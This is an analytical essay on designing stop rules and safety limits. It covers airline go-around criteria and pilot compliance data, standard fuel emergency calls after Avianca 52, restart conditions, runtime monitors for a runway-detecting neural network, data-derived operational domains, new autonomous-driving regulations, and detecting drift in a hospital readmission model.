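In a stabilised approach, the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and set up for landing well before it reaches the runway. If it isn't, the crew should go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again or flying elsewhere. In 2000, Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, published its recommended elements of a stabilised approach, including the heights by which the aircraft must be stable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) gives these as 1,000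 feet above the ground in cloud or poor visibility and 500 feet in good visibility. In a circling approach, where the pilot manoeuvres by eye to line up with the runway, the wings should be level by 300 feet.

Airlines write their own versions. *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft* (Campbell, Zaal and colleagues at NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)) lists typical limits from a study by the International Air Transport Association. A "dot" is a division on the cockpit instrument that shows how far the aircraft is from the radio beams guiding it to the runway.

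| Quantity | Typical limit |
|---|---|
| Height by which the approach must be stable | 1,000 feet in poor visibility, 500 feet in good visibility |
| Sideways deviation (localiser) | Half a dot to one dot |
| Vertical deviation (glideslope) | One dot |
| Airspeed | From 5 knots below the reference landing speed to 10–20 knots above it |
| Rate of descent | 1,000 feet per minute |
| Engine power | Above idle and suited to the conditions |
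| Configuration | Landing gear down, flaps set for landing, spoilers armed |
| Bank angle | Less than 25 degrees, with wings level by 300–500 feet |

A criterion needs to state both the limits and what operators must do when they cross one. In 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 ran off the end of a runway at Little Rock after an unstable approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, recommended that the FAA define both a stabilised approach and the conditions that require a go-around. According to Campbell and colleagues, the FAA published targets for the approach but no specific guidance on when to go around. In 2012 the NTSB closed its recommendation and rated the FAA's response unsatisfactory.

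### Choosing the words

The rule has to state exactly which observation counts. In later simulator tests, Campbell, Zaal and colleagues found that pilots in the Boeing 737 most often broke the airspeed limit, usually by 1 or 2 knots (*Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*). Their landings were indistinguishable from landings after stable approaches, and turbulence alone can move the reading that much. Many of the pilots wanted the rule to permit momentary deviations. A rule could do this by requiring that the speed stay over the limit for, say, three seconds. An aircraft descending at 900 feet per minute loses 45 feet in that time, so the wait is acceptable at 500 feet but much less so at 100.

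The rule also has to specify which instrument is used to judge the limit. At the San Francisco runway used in the tests, the guidance lights beside the runway and the radio glideslope mark slightly different paths, so a pilot who correctly followed the lights could break the glideslope limit.

Even the number of limits that must be exceeded is open to interpretation. Most airline policies require a go-around when the aircraft exceeds any one limit. Blajev and Curtis report that airlines had set their flight-data programs to flag an approach only when it exceeded more than one, so a crew could break the airline's rule without appearing in its statistics. They also report that an FAA data-sharing program required more than two.

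Blajev and Curtis distinguish active calls, which a pilot makes on every approach, from passive calls, which a pilot makes only if something is wrong. If a pilot makes no passive call, the approach may be stable, or the pilot may have missed the deviation or been afraid to challenge the captain. A missing active call, however, is itself a sign of trouble, such as an incapacitated pilot. Blajev and Curtis also warn against answering a height check with "Landing", because it makes the landing sound settled and a later go-around harder to call.

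The rule should state how long the required action applies. A crew can go around until it deploys reverse thrust after touchdown, and an approach that was stable at 500 feet can become unstable at 200. But most standard calls are tied to the height at which the approach must be stable, so there may be no formal check for some time after the aircraft descends below that height.

Overrides are harder to get right. Suppose an airline requires a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Pilots will probably accept this on a short, wet runway with a tailwind but find it excessive on a long, dry one. Blajev and Curtis suggest letting the crew extend the limit to ten seconds on the long runway if everyone agrees before the descent and the runway exceeds the necessary length by a set percentage. The crew still uses its judgement, but before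 it has any stake in completing the landing. A sensible additional rule is that either pilot can order a go-around at any time and nobody can waive one during the approach.

The right default under doubt depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose stopping costs $C$, continuing after a crossing causes harm $H$, and the chance that a crossing has occurred is $p$. If stopping prevents the harm, it is the better choice when

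$$pH>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{H}.$$

If a crossing would do 1,000 times as much harm as stopping, a 0.1% chance of a crossing is enough to justify stopping. An operator who doesn't know whether the line was crossed will almost always put the chance higher than that, so the default should be to stop. Nobody can do this calculation reliably at 400 feet, so the rule should include the result. The rule also needs a deadline, because otherwise people can keep looking for a better reading while the system keeps running. Stopping must also be safe at that point, which it was not for the RBMK reactor at Chernobyl.

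A hypothetical rule might read, "From 300 feet until reverse thrust, go around if the airspeed stays more than 10 knots above target for three seconds, or if either pilot cannot confirm the speed. Either pilot may make the call, and nobody may cancel it."

### What crews do

In Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), vice president Greg Marshall said about 4% of approaches are unstable and only about 3% of those end in a go-around. At those rates, 4,000 of every 100,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would go around from 120 of them and continue the other 3,880.

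These figures are approximate and fairly old. The 2017 report draws largely on analyses from 2011 or earlier, supplemented by off-the-record accounts from organisations that put compliance at 3 to 5%. The NASA and FAA researchers later cited the Foundation's 3% without measuring it again, so their papers don't independently confirm it. Airlines in 2026 may comply at a different rate. Even in 2017, a couple of airlines reported compliance close to 100%.

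To find out why crews continued, the Foundation commissioned The Presage Group, a consultancy where Curtis worked, to survey pilots online. The survey collected anonymous answers from 2,340 pilots with a median of 10,000 flying hours. Each recalled a recent unstable approach and described the aircraft, the weather, the cockpit conversation and their own thinking. Some had experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to recall one or the other, so that differences between the groups would reflect the situation more than the type of pilot.

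The clearest difference was in perceived risk. On a six-point scale of how risky or unmanageable the instability seemed, pilots recalling a landing gave an average rating of 2.36, compared with 4.20 for those recalling a go-around. Pilots recalling a landing also scored lower on anticipating a go-around and on feeling that something was wrong, and only 46% of them said the crew had discussed going around. Across the whole survey, 56% of go-around pilots recalled someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who had landed.

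Some popular explanations had less support. The two randomly assigned groups reported similar levels of fatigue, company pressure to land, and confidence in their ability to fly a go-around. About half of each group (45% and 50%, not a statistically significant difference) said their company reprimanded pilots for landing from unstable approaches. This is some evidence that threatening pilots with a reprimand would not change much.

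The survey has weaknesses. Pilots were recalling events from about three years earlier on average, and they knew how each had ended. Someone who landed safely may remember the approach as less risky than it seemed at the time. The randomly assigned groups also differed in size, making up 16% and 36% of the sample. Either the researchers divided the pilots unevenly on purpose or more people dropped out of one group, which would weaken the comparison.

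Managers often didn't know how bad compliance was. In a separate survey for managers, 68% did not know the industry's compliance rate and 55% did not know their own company's, according to Flight Safety Foundation's report on a talk Curtis gave in 2014. Only 164 of the survey's 880 visitors completed it, and Blajev and Curtis used 128 of the responses. Respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most managers, so the true percentages may be higher.

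### Enforce the rule or change it?

The case for stricter enforcement starts with accident data. About 65% of accidents happen during approach and landing. A Foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions (in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway) found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. Blajev and Curtis multiply the two figures and conclude that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents.

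This multiplication is valid only if the 83% applies to every approach and landing accident. The report also mentions an analysis that puts the preventable share of those accidents at more than 80%, so 54% may be about right. But runway excursions were only a third of all accidents. If the 83% covers excursions alone, as the report's own summary has it, the product is

$$0.83\times 33\%\approx 27\%.$$

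That would still be a very large benefit for a single decision, before subtracting any accidents that the extra go-arounds cause.

The argument against the criteria is that they don't track the danger well. Nearly all unstable approaches end in a safe landing, and just over half of the runway excursions followed a stable approach. The criteria can also confuse pilots. They allow a pilot on a circling approach to still be turning at 300 feet, so pilots can easily conclude that an instrument approach can safely be off its path at the same height.

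The survey data give this side some support. Of the pilots randomly assigned to recall a landing, 85% had flown in good visibility, compared with 73% of those recalling a go-around. The landing group also reported wind shear and contaminated runways less often. So crews were continuing more often when conditions were better, roughly as a good rule would require.

The point about stable approaches is weaker than it sounds, because stable approaches are far more common. Curtis, in *Go Around Decision Making*, counts 277 excursions off the side of the runway and 243 off the end, and says that 66% and 37% of them followed a stable approach. (His slides also class 44% of the side excursions as unstable, which can't be right alongside 66%, but the 66% fits the overall figure of just over half.) Together, about 47.5% of the excursions followed unstable approaches, which make up only about 4% of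 landings. Per landing, the risk after an unstable approach is higher by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{47.5/3{,}880}{52.5/96{,}000}\approx 22.$$

The calculation combines figures from different datasets, and bad weather can cause both an unstable approach and an excursion. Even so, a factor of this size suggests that the criteria pick out dangerous approaches fairly well.

They can do this and still require many unnecessary go-arounds. Suppose that one landing in a million ends in an excursion (an invented figure). Then about one unstable landing in 82,000 does, and full compliance would take about 82,000 go-arounds to prevent one excursion, assuming that going around always works. Go-arounds also carry risk. Crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits, in one go-around out of ten, which would make about 8,200 such events. By the inequality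 above, going around from every unstable approach is worthwhile only if an excursion is at least 82,000 times as bad as a go-around. That may be true of a fatal crash but hardly of an aircraft that rolls gently onto the grass.

A pilot could continue unstable approaches for a whole career without an accident and reasonably come to see the limit as over-cautious. Blajev and Curtis call this the "normalisation of deviance", a term from studies of the Space Shuttle disasters, and it closely resembles the drift that Rasmussen described. But the 3,880 continued approaches also include the worst ones. Once crews routinely ignore a limit, they can no longer use it to recognise an approach they really must abandon.

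Blajev and Curtis want airlines to set compliance targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew, but they also want to revise the criteria so that crews need not go around from very low-risk approaches. Curtis (2017) asked ICAO to require airlines to track compliance and set targets, and in the same presentation asked it to change "shall" to "should" in its elements of a stable approach. The two requests are compatible only if some other line stays mandatory. Strictly enforcing the existing criteria would probably be a mistake. It makes more sense to find a narrower rule that crews accept, and then enforce it fully.

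### Simulator tests of a lower gate

The NASA and FAA researchers looked for such a rule in three experiments with Boeing 737, Boeing 747 and Airbus A330 simulators. They wanted to know whether the final decision could wait until 300 feet, as the Foundation had proposed, and whether crews could manage with fewer criteria.

In the first experiment, 36 airline pilots had to land every time, however bad the approach. This let the researchers measure what happens after approaches that a crew should abandon. Each run began at 100, 300 or 500 feet, with one of 55 combinations of height, speed, position and rate of descent. The worst combination at 500 feet put the aircraft 20 knots too fast, one and a half dots too high and to the right, and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The researchers added a tailwind, turbulence and a wet runway, assuming that limits that worked in these conditions would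 also work in easier ones. A landing counted as good if the aircraft touched down between 1,000 and 2,000 feet past the start of the runway, close to the centreline and descending at no more than 6 feet per second.

Pilots could mostly correct deviations from 300 feet as well as from 500, but they often could not do so from 100 feet. Using the combined data from all three experiments, Campbell and colleagues estimate that deviations at 100 feet moved the touchdown point by up to about 500 feet along the runway and 20 feet sideways. For deviations at 300 or 500 feet, the figures were about 100 feet and 2 feet.

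In the second experiment, 24 pilots made 1,008 landings in different winds and visibility. Wind affected touchdown more than any other variable. Oddly, the paper still concludes that wind and visibility have little effect compared with the state of the aircraft, and it proposes the same criteria for all weather. The reason it gives is that the target speed already includes a correction for wind. But a correction to speed doesn't obviously deal with a crosswind, which in these tests pushed landings away from the centreline. The proposal to use the same criteria in all weather needs more evidence.

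In the third experiment, the same 24 pilots could go around. Each approach was stable at 1,000 feet. In most, the simulator disturbed the aircraft's speed or path below 500 feet, early enough that the pilots might still correct it by 300 feet. The pilots had orders to go around if the aircraft was outside the proposed limits at 300 feet or if either pilot was uncomfortable. They went around in 416 of 768 approaches, often well before reaching 300 feet.

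The final proposal has five criteria at 300 feet:

- airspeed no lower than the target and at most 10 knots above it
- less than one dot of sideways deviation
- less than one dot of vertical deviation
- no alert from the system that warns of dangerous proximity to the ground
- engines running above idle

The last was added because many pilots asked for it. At 1,000 and 500 feet, the crew checks the same items, calls out any deviation and corrects it if possible. This is a caution line followed by a stop line, as in the traffic-light schemes for earthquakes.

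Fourteen of the 24 pilots found the criteria they had tested acceptable, but half wanted to change the 300-foot height, and many of those preferred 500 or 1,000 feet. The pilots' personal tolerance for risk varied so widely that probably no single rule would satisfy everyone.

The experiments show what pilots can correct, not what crews will do in service. The pilots had no passengers or schedule to worry about, and in the first two experiments they were told about the deviation before each run. In the third, they went around from 54% of approaches, but that rate is weak evidence of how often they would do so at work. About 4,400 landings are also too few to reveal a difference in accidents if only one unstable landing in 82,000 ends in an excursion. The results make a 300-foot gate plausible, but an airline that adopts it would still have to monitor both compliance and landings.

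### Leaving the decision to people or machines

An automatic system would solve the problem of compliance, but it would also act on every false alert.

| | When the alert is false | When the alert is true |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | They may correctly dismiss it, or stop needlessly | They may stop in time, stop late or carry on |
| The system acts automatically | It always stops, with whatever cost and risk that brings | It stops promptly, if the equipment works |

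Suppose there are 100 alerts, of which 10 are true, and each stop causes a loss of one unit. An automatic system stops at every alert, for a total loss of 100 units. A fairly good operator stops for 9 of the 10 true alerts and 18 of the 90 false ones, for a loss of 27 units plus the harm $H$ from the one missed crossing. The automatic system is therefore better if $H$ exceeds 73 units. An operator who acts on a random 3% of alerts avoids 97 stops but misses 9.7 crossings on average, so the automatic system is better if $H$ exceeds 10 units. The choice depends as much on how well people respond in practice as on the size of the harm.

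When a reactor needs protection within seconds, there is no time for discussion, and shutting it down is usually safe. A go-around, however, can begin close to other traffic and in difficult weather, and the crew may have information that the monitor lacks.

An intermediate option is to automate the alert and leave the action to the crew. Blajev and Curtis think this could be the most effective way to improve go-around decisions. With an automatic alert, a first officer doesn't have to contradict a captain to raise the problem. The alert can also repeat and become more urgent until the crew has corrected the problem, as ground-proximity warnings do. But a pilot who flies 400 approaches a year, 4% of them unstable, would hear about 16 alerts, nearly all before landings that ended well. Pilots could easily stop taking the alert seriously if it were based on a limit they already consider unrealistic.

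### Avianca 52 and the word "emergency"

A crew can know it is in danger and still fail to declare an emergency. On 25 January 1990, Avianca Flight 52, a Boeing 707 from Colombia, ran out of fuel near New York's Kennedy airport and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board.

Controllers had kept the aircraft waiting for about an hour and a quarter because of bad weather and heavy traffic. The first officer, who handled the radio, told them that the crew needed "priority", could wait only about five more minutes and could no longer reach Boston, their alternate airport. After the first attempt to land failed, the captain told him to say that they had an emergency. He told the controller that they were running out of fuel but never used the word "emergency" or the distress call "Mayday". When a controller asked whether they had enough fuel for a longer route back to the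 runway, he answered that he guessed so.

The NTSB blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and for not communicating the emergency. It also listed the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. Someone could have worked out from the first officer's messages that the aircraft was in serious trouble. But "priority" did not oblige the controllers to do anything specific, and the information reached different controllers at different times. Each would have had to piece it together while directing other aircraft.

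ICAO introduced two standard fuel calls in 2012. A pilot says "minimum fuel" after committing to a particular airport, when any change to the existing clearance may mean landing with less than the planned final reserve. For a jet, this reserve is normally enough fuel for 30 minutes of holding. With this call, the pilot warns controllers that further delay could cause an emergency, but does not declare one. The pilot says "Mayday, Mayday, Mayday, fuel" when the calculated fuel on landing at the nearest safe airport is below the final reserve.

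Each call is tied to a number that the crew can calculate, so a pilot doesn't have to decide whether the situation feels bad enough. If the final reserve is 2,000 kilograms and the plane is expected to land with 1,800, the crew makes the Mayday call, even if the engines are running normally and the landing will probably succeed. The controller doesn't have to guess how worried the pilot is. Fixed words are especially useful when the two speak different first languages, or when one of them is reluctant to make a fuss.

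### Conditions for starting again

A rule that requires people to stop should also state when they may restart. Otherwise the argument that the rule was meant to prevent happens after the stop, when the pressure to resume may be greater. American reactor licences and the British fracturing rule both give the final decision on restarting to a regulator. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes that an AI system that has entered a safe state should need authorisation from an accountable person before it recovers. The paper reports no tests of this design.

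Besides a signature, a useful restart rule requires that someone has found the cause of the crossing, or at least ruled out the causes that would make a second attempt dangerous. The reading should be back on the safe side by a stated amount, as with the two thresholds for an alarm flood, and the monitor should be working. Where time allows, someone whose output does not depend on the restart should authorise it.

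An airline crew can't wait for a regulator to authorise a second approach, so it has to authorise its own. It can still check whether the problem with the first approach, such as a strong tailwind, has changed. It also has to set aside enough fuel for a second approach before beginning the first. The crew of Avianca 52 was right to abandon a landing when it could not see the runway, but by then the aircraft did not have enough fuel for another attempt.

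Crews or plant operators who have stopped several times for no good reason may fairly ask for a different limit. That request belongs in a later review, and the old limit applies until the review is finished.

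## Learned components: detecting that conditions have left the tested range

Developers train a learned component, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, on one set of examples and test it on another. Their evidence of its safety covers only inputs that resemble those examples. The safety boundary is the edge of this tested range. Nobody knows exactly where that edge is, so engineers can't state it as a single number, as they can with a pressure vessel's safety limit.

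### A boundary with a million dimensions

A colour image 640 pixels high and wide consists of about 1.2 million numbers, so the boundary is in principle a surface in a space with that many dimensions. Engineers cannot write it down as a list of limits on pixels, because the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself. The network can easily handle two images of the same runway that differ in nearly every pixel, yet an attacker can make it fail with a change too small for a person to notice.

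Describing the conditions instead of the pixels helps, but testing still can't cover them all. Six numbers describe an aircraft's position and tilt on approach. Dividing each into ten ranges gives a million combinations, and differences in weather, light and the runway's appearance add more. The network in the experiment below was trained on 6,410 images, which cover at most 0.64% of the million. Developers rely on the network to generalise across the gaps. It often does, but they can't tell in advance where it will fail.

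People often call the controls on such systems "guardrails". University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces a paper on the concept, asks whether this view is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific controls. The metaphor is misleading in at least one way, because a road engineer puts a guardrail at an edge everyone can see, whereas with a learned component most of the effort goes into finding the edge.

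### Three kinds of runtime monitor

Nobody can observe the boundary directly, so engineers monitor proxies for it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available monitors by what they measure. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work.

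| Monitor | What it measures | What a crossing means | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain monitor (ODD) | Stated conditions such as position, speed and weather, often with separate sensors | The system is outside the conditions it was designed for | Errors inside the domain, and any condition without a sensor |
| Input monitor ("out-of-distribution") | Properties of the input, compared with the training data | The training data contained few or no such inputs | Errors on ordinary inputs, and changes in properties it doesn't measure |
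| Behaviour monitor ("out-of-model-scope") | The model's internal values, confidence or outputs | The model's behaviour differs from its behaviour when it is right | Errors that look like normal behaviour |

Domain monitors mostly apply fixed rules, so engineers can verify them much as they would any other alarm. Input monitors usually learn what is normal from the training data. Some behaviour monitors reject an output when the model's confidence is low, though neural networks are often very confident when they are wrong. Others look for inconsistencies, such as a runway that vanishes from one video frame and reappears in the next.

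Researchers often call a detector "out-of-distribution" even when it uses the model's internal values. Dario and colleagues want to reserve the term for monitors that use only the model's inputs. When a detector combines inputs and internal values, an operator who gets an alert can't tell whether the input was strange or the model processed a normal input incorrectly. The operator therefore doesn't know whether to clean the camera, which helps only if the input was strange.

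### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues then tried a simple monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway during landing. The design domain required a marked and fully visible runway, in clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft also had to be within a cone, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out and within 4 degrees to either side, with limits on its angle of descent and tilt.

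The dataset provided 12,212 synthetic training images, made with Google Earth Studio. About 64% were taken from inside the cone. The researchers discarded the rest, leaving 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of 5 others for validation. They tested the network on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, including some images taken from outside the cone.

The domain monitor checked only the cone, because the dataset had no weather information. The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training data. For the behaviour monitor, the researchers recorded values from the network's last layer before its output whenever the network correctly detected a runway in the training data. They sorted these values into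 groups and enclosed each group in a box, with a lowest and highest value in each dimension. The monitor rejected detections whose values fell outside all the boxes.

An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there or placed it too inaccurately. The researchers used three metrics, each a share of all images. Safety gain is the share the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share the network got right but the monitor rejected. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

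| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain and behaviour | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The paper emphasises that the monitors complement each other, and the figures support this. Each one caught about a fifth of the errors. Three independent monitors with those rates would together catch 51%, and these caught 48%, so they overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance.

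But the three monitors also rejected 41% of all images. Discarding 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so the monitors' 48% is not much of an improvement. The error rate fell only from 20.2% across all images to 17.7% among those the monitors accepted. A pilot would hardly notice this gain in reliability, and the system would be unavailable two-fifths of the time. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and better ones may well do better.

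### An unusual input is not a wrong output

The weak results all arise because an unusual input and a wrong output are different events, and a monitor for one is only a rough proxy for the other. In the runway test, the network was wrong on 22% of the images outside the landing cone and just under 20% of those inside, so it apparently generalised quite well beyond its training conditions. A rejection by the domain monitor is therefore very weak evidence that a particular output is wrong. The monitor is still useful because, without testing the network outside the cone, the designers would have no evidence that it works there.

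A second experiment separated the two events further. The researchers degraded the test images in five ways, such as blur and fog, each at three levels of severity. The table shows how the input monitor performed on some of these degradations.

| Test images | Network wrong | Images the monitor rejected | Errors the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not degraded | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% |
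| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 76% |
| Mild random noise | 32% | Nearly 100% | 100% |

With mild noise, the monitor rejected almost every image, although the network was still right on two out of three. With medium frosted blur, the network's error rate almost doubled but the monitor's rejection rate didn't change, so an operator watching that rate would have had no sign of trouble. Presumably this kind of blur leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their usual ranges. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for degraded images because such images are rare in practice. That is reasonable for the noise, but it doesn't address the monitor's failure to respond to the blur.

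The behaviour monitor performed worst when the network also performed worst. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of these errors, compared with 20% on the original images. The researchers attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the model, since whatever disturbs the model also disturbs the monitor. Another likely reason is that this monitor examines detections, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway. The stall warning on Air France 447 had a similar defect, since it stopped sounding when the stall was deepest. The researchers therefore recommend rejecting clearly abnormal inputs first and using the behaviour monitor only on the rest.

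Fog also exposed a gap in the domain monitor. The written domain excluded fog, so every foggy image was a crossing. But the researchers had altered only the pixels, and the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and tilt, so it could not have detected any of these crossings. A condition in the written domain isn't really part of the criterion unless a sensor measures it.

### Deriving the domain from data

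Experts usually write the design domain by hand. They can often give a range for each parameter, but it is harder for them to list how the parameters depend on each other. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) build the domain from recorded operating conditions instead.

Each recorded condition becomes a point, surrounded by a bell-shaped "affinity" that is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition $x$, the method combines the affinities $\alpha_i(x)$ to all $N$ points into one score:

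$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

If $x$ has an affinity of 0.6 to one point, 0.5 to another and almost none to the rest, its score is $1-0.4\times0.5=0.8$. Points in well-sampled regions get wider bells, which bridge the gaps between neighbours, and isolated points get narrower ones. If engineers also have examples of conditions that are definitely outside the domain, the method shrinks the bells that contribute most to these examples' scores until each one scores below a set maximum.

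A condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold $\zeta$. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some of the recorded conditions and decide what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. With 99 held-back conditions and a 10% limit, they set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. When a new condition from the same source is ranked with these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 10%.

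This guarantee limits only false alarms, not how often the monitor accepts a dangerous condition. It also assumes that future conditions come from the same source as the recorded ones, and people install such a monitor because this may stop being true.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they knew. For the vertical part, 622,110 recorded states and a 10% allowance for wrongful exclusions gave a threshold of 0.9923. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the domain, but it wrongly excluded 41% of the valid test conditions for the vertical part and 54% for the horizontal part. These rates were far above the 10% allowance because many test conditions lay in parts of the domain that the recordings did not cover.

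The method did much better at excluding a hole in the data. In a separate test, the researchers removed a region from the recorded states and measured how often the method wrongly accepted points from it. A convex hull, the simplest alternative, accepted 55% of the points, because it wraps the data in a shape without dents and so tends to include such holes. The new method accepted 4.2%, and about 0.6% once it had examples from the region.

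According to the paper, such a domain shows where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions if they are common in the recordings and excludes safe ones if nobody recorded them. The researchers haven't tested the effect of mislabelled examples or of conditions in service that differ from those during development. They present the result as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case and a complement to expert judgement.

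The first of these limits is serious wherever practice has drifted. Airline crews continued most unstable approaches, so a domain derived from records of completed landings would include many of them, making normalised deviance part of the specification. Experts therefore need to label known dangerous conditions as outside the domain, however often they occur.

Christensen and colleagues also suggest using the score for graded warnings, with a caution line before the stop line, because the score falls smoothly as conditions move away from the data. This is probably a good idea, but with the stop line at 0.9923, the caution line has to fit between 0.9923 and 1. The designers would need to check that a system drifting outwards spends long enough in that narrow band for anyone to respond.

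### Leaving the design domain on the road

Automated driving now has international rules on this subject. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements, and an official expected them to enter into force in January 2027.

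The manufacturer must first define the design domain. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says the description must cover geographic limits, the type and condition of the road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. Another firm's summary, Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says the system must drive safely within this domain, manage transitions between automated and manual driving, and carry out a safe fallback manoeuvre when required. To do so, it must recognise when any of the stated conditions is about to stop being met.

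The framework also assumes that a vehicle's software won't keep learning in service in ways that change how it drives. This restriction is sensible because, if the software changed itself, the tested range could shift without anyone altering the written domain, much as the safe region of the Chernobyl reactor shifted as its fuel aged.

China's standard applies to Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but someone must take over on request, and to Level 4 systems, which need no such person. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It must be able to change lanes to do so, since an emergency stop in the fast lane would be risky. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that China published the standard on 30 July 2026 and will apply it to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027.

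How early must the car detect that its domain is about to end? Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and gives the driver 10 seconds to take over. If nobody responds, it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a figure that appears in a proposed amendment to the UN text listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It then needs

$$30\times10+\frac{30^2}{2\times4}=300+112.5\approx 413\text{ metres}$$

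to stop before the edge. For a geographic limit this is easy, because a map can give kilometres of notice. A fog bank is much harder. If the sensors first register the fog at 150 metres, the car will reach it after 5 seconds and be inside it for the second half of the handover and all of the braking. The fallback manoeuvre must therefore work for a while outside the design domain, or the car must slow down when fog is merely likely. Designers who test the fallback only in good weather would repeat the mistake of the RBMK, whose shutdown was least safe when operators most needed it.

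On 1 March 2019, near Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla Model 3 drove into the side of a lorry that was crossing the highway, killing the car's driver. Tesla's Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed. Tesla had designed it for roads without crossing traffic, but the car did not check whether it was on such a road, and drivers could switch Autopilot on elsewhere. Neither the driver nor the system braked. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for relying too much on the automation. It also listed Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing factor.

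A map that marks junctions would have been enough to detect that conditions had left the tested range. Tesla's position was that the driver of an assistance system decides where it is suitable, which leaves the monitoring to the person whom the automation has made less attentive. The Korea Herald notes that the new UN rules don't cover assisted systems, so they would not have settled the matter.

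### When the true outcome arrives weeks later

If a car fails to detect a lorry, the driver finds out at once, but a hospital may have to wait weeks to learn that a model was wrong. By then, the model may have been wrong about hundreds of patients.

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of being readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The model flags 10 patients a day as high risk, and normally 30% of them are readmitted. Then something changes, and the rate falls to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff need the outcomes of about 120 flagged patients. It takes 12 days to flag that many and another 30 days until the last outcome is known. If the fall began on day 1, the hospital learns of it on day 42, after the model has flagged 420 patients. CUSUM can use the evidence more efficiently as it comes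 in, but it can't shorten the wait for each outcome.

Whether staff can get an answer sooner by watching an earlier outcome, such as readmission within 7 days, depends heavily on the number of patients. Suppose that 40% of readmissions happen in that first week, both before and after the change. The rate to watch then falls from 12% to 8%. This is a smaller difference in a rarer event, so staff need about 360 patients instead of 120. Flagging that many takes 36 days, and the last outcome takes another 7, so the total is 43 days, which is no faster than using the full outcome. In a hospital group that flags 100 patients a day, staff would have an answer in about 11 days with the early outcome, compared with 31 with the full one.

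Staff can also watch signals that are available immediately, such as the patients' data and the model's risk scores. How well these track a real fall in accuracy depends on what caused the fall.

| What changed | Patients' data and risk scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory reports a blood test in new units | Change the same day | Probably falls |
| A new ward sends older patients, whom the model handles well | Change within days | Stays the same |
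| A local clinic starts home visits that prevent readmissions | Stay the same | Falls |

In the first case, the proxy gives about six weeks' warning. In the second, it produces a false alarm. In the third, it can't detect the change, however sensitive it is, because the patients look the same as before and only the link between their data and their outcomes has changed. Formal tests of observability check for this situation, in which two different histories produce identical readings. The hospital cases are invented, but the same problem occurred with the runway network, where medium frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate without changing the input monitor's rejection rate.

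The true outcome can also mislead. If nurses phone every flagged patient and the calls prevent some readmissions, the model appears less accurate because people are making good use of it. To distinguish this from a real drop in accuracy, the hospital needs a comparison, such as a group of flagged patients who don't get a call. It may be unwilling to withhold calls if it believes they work.

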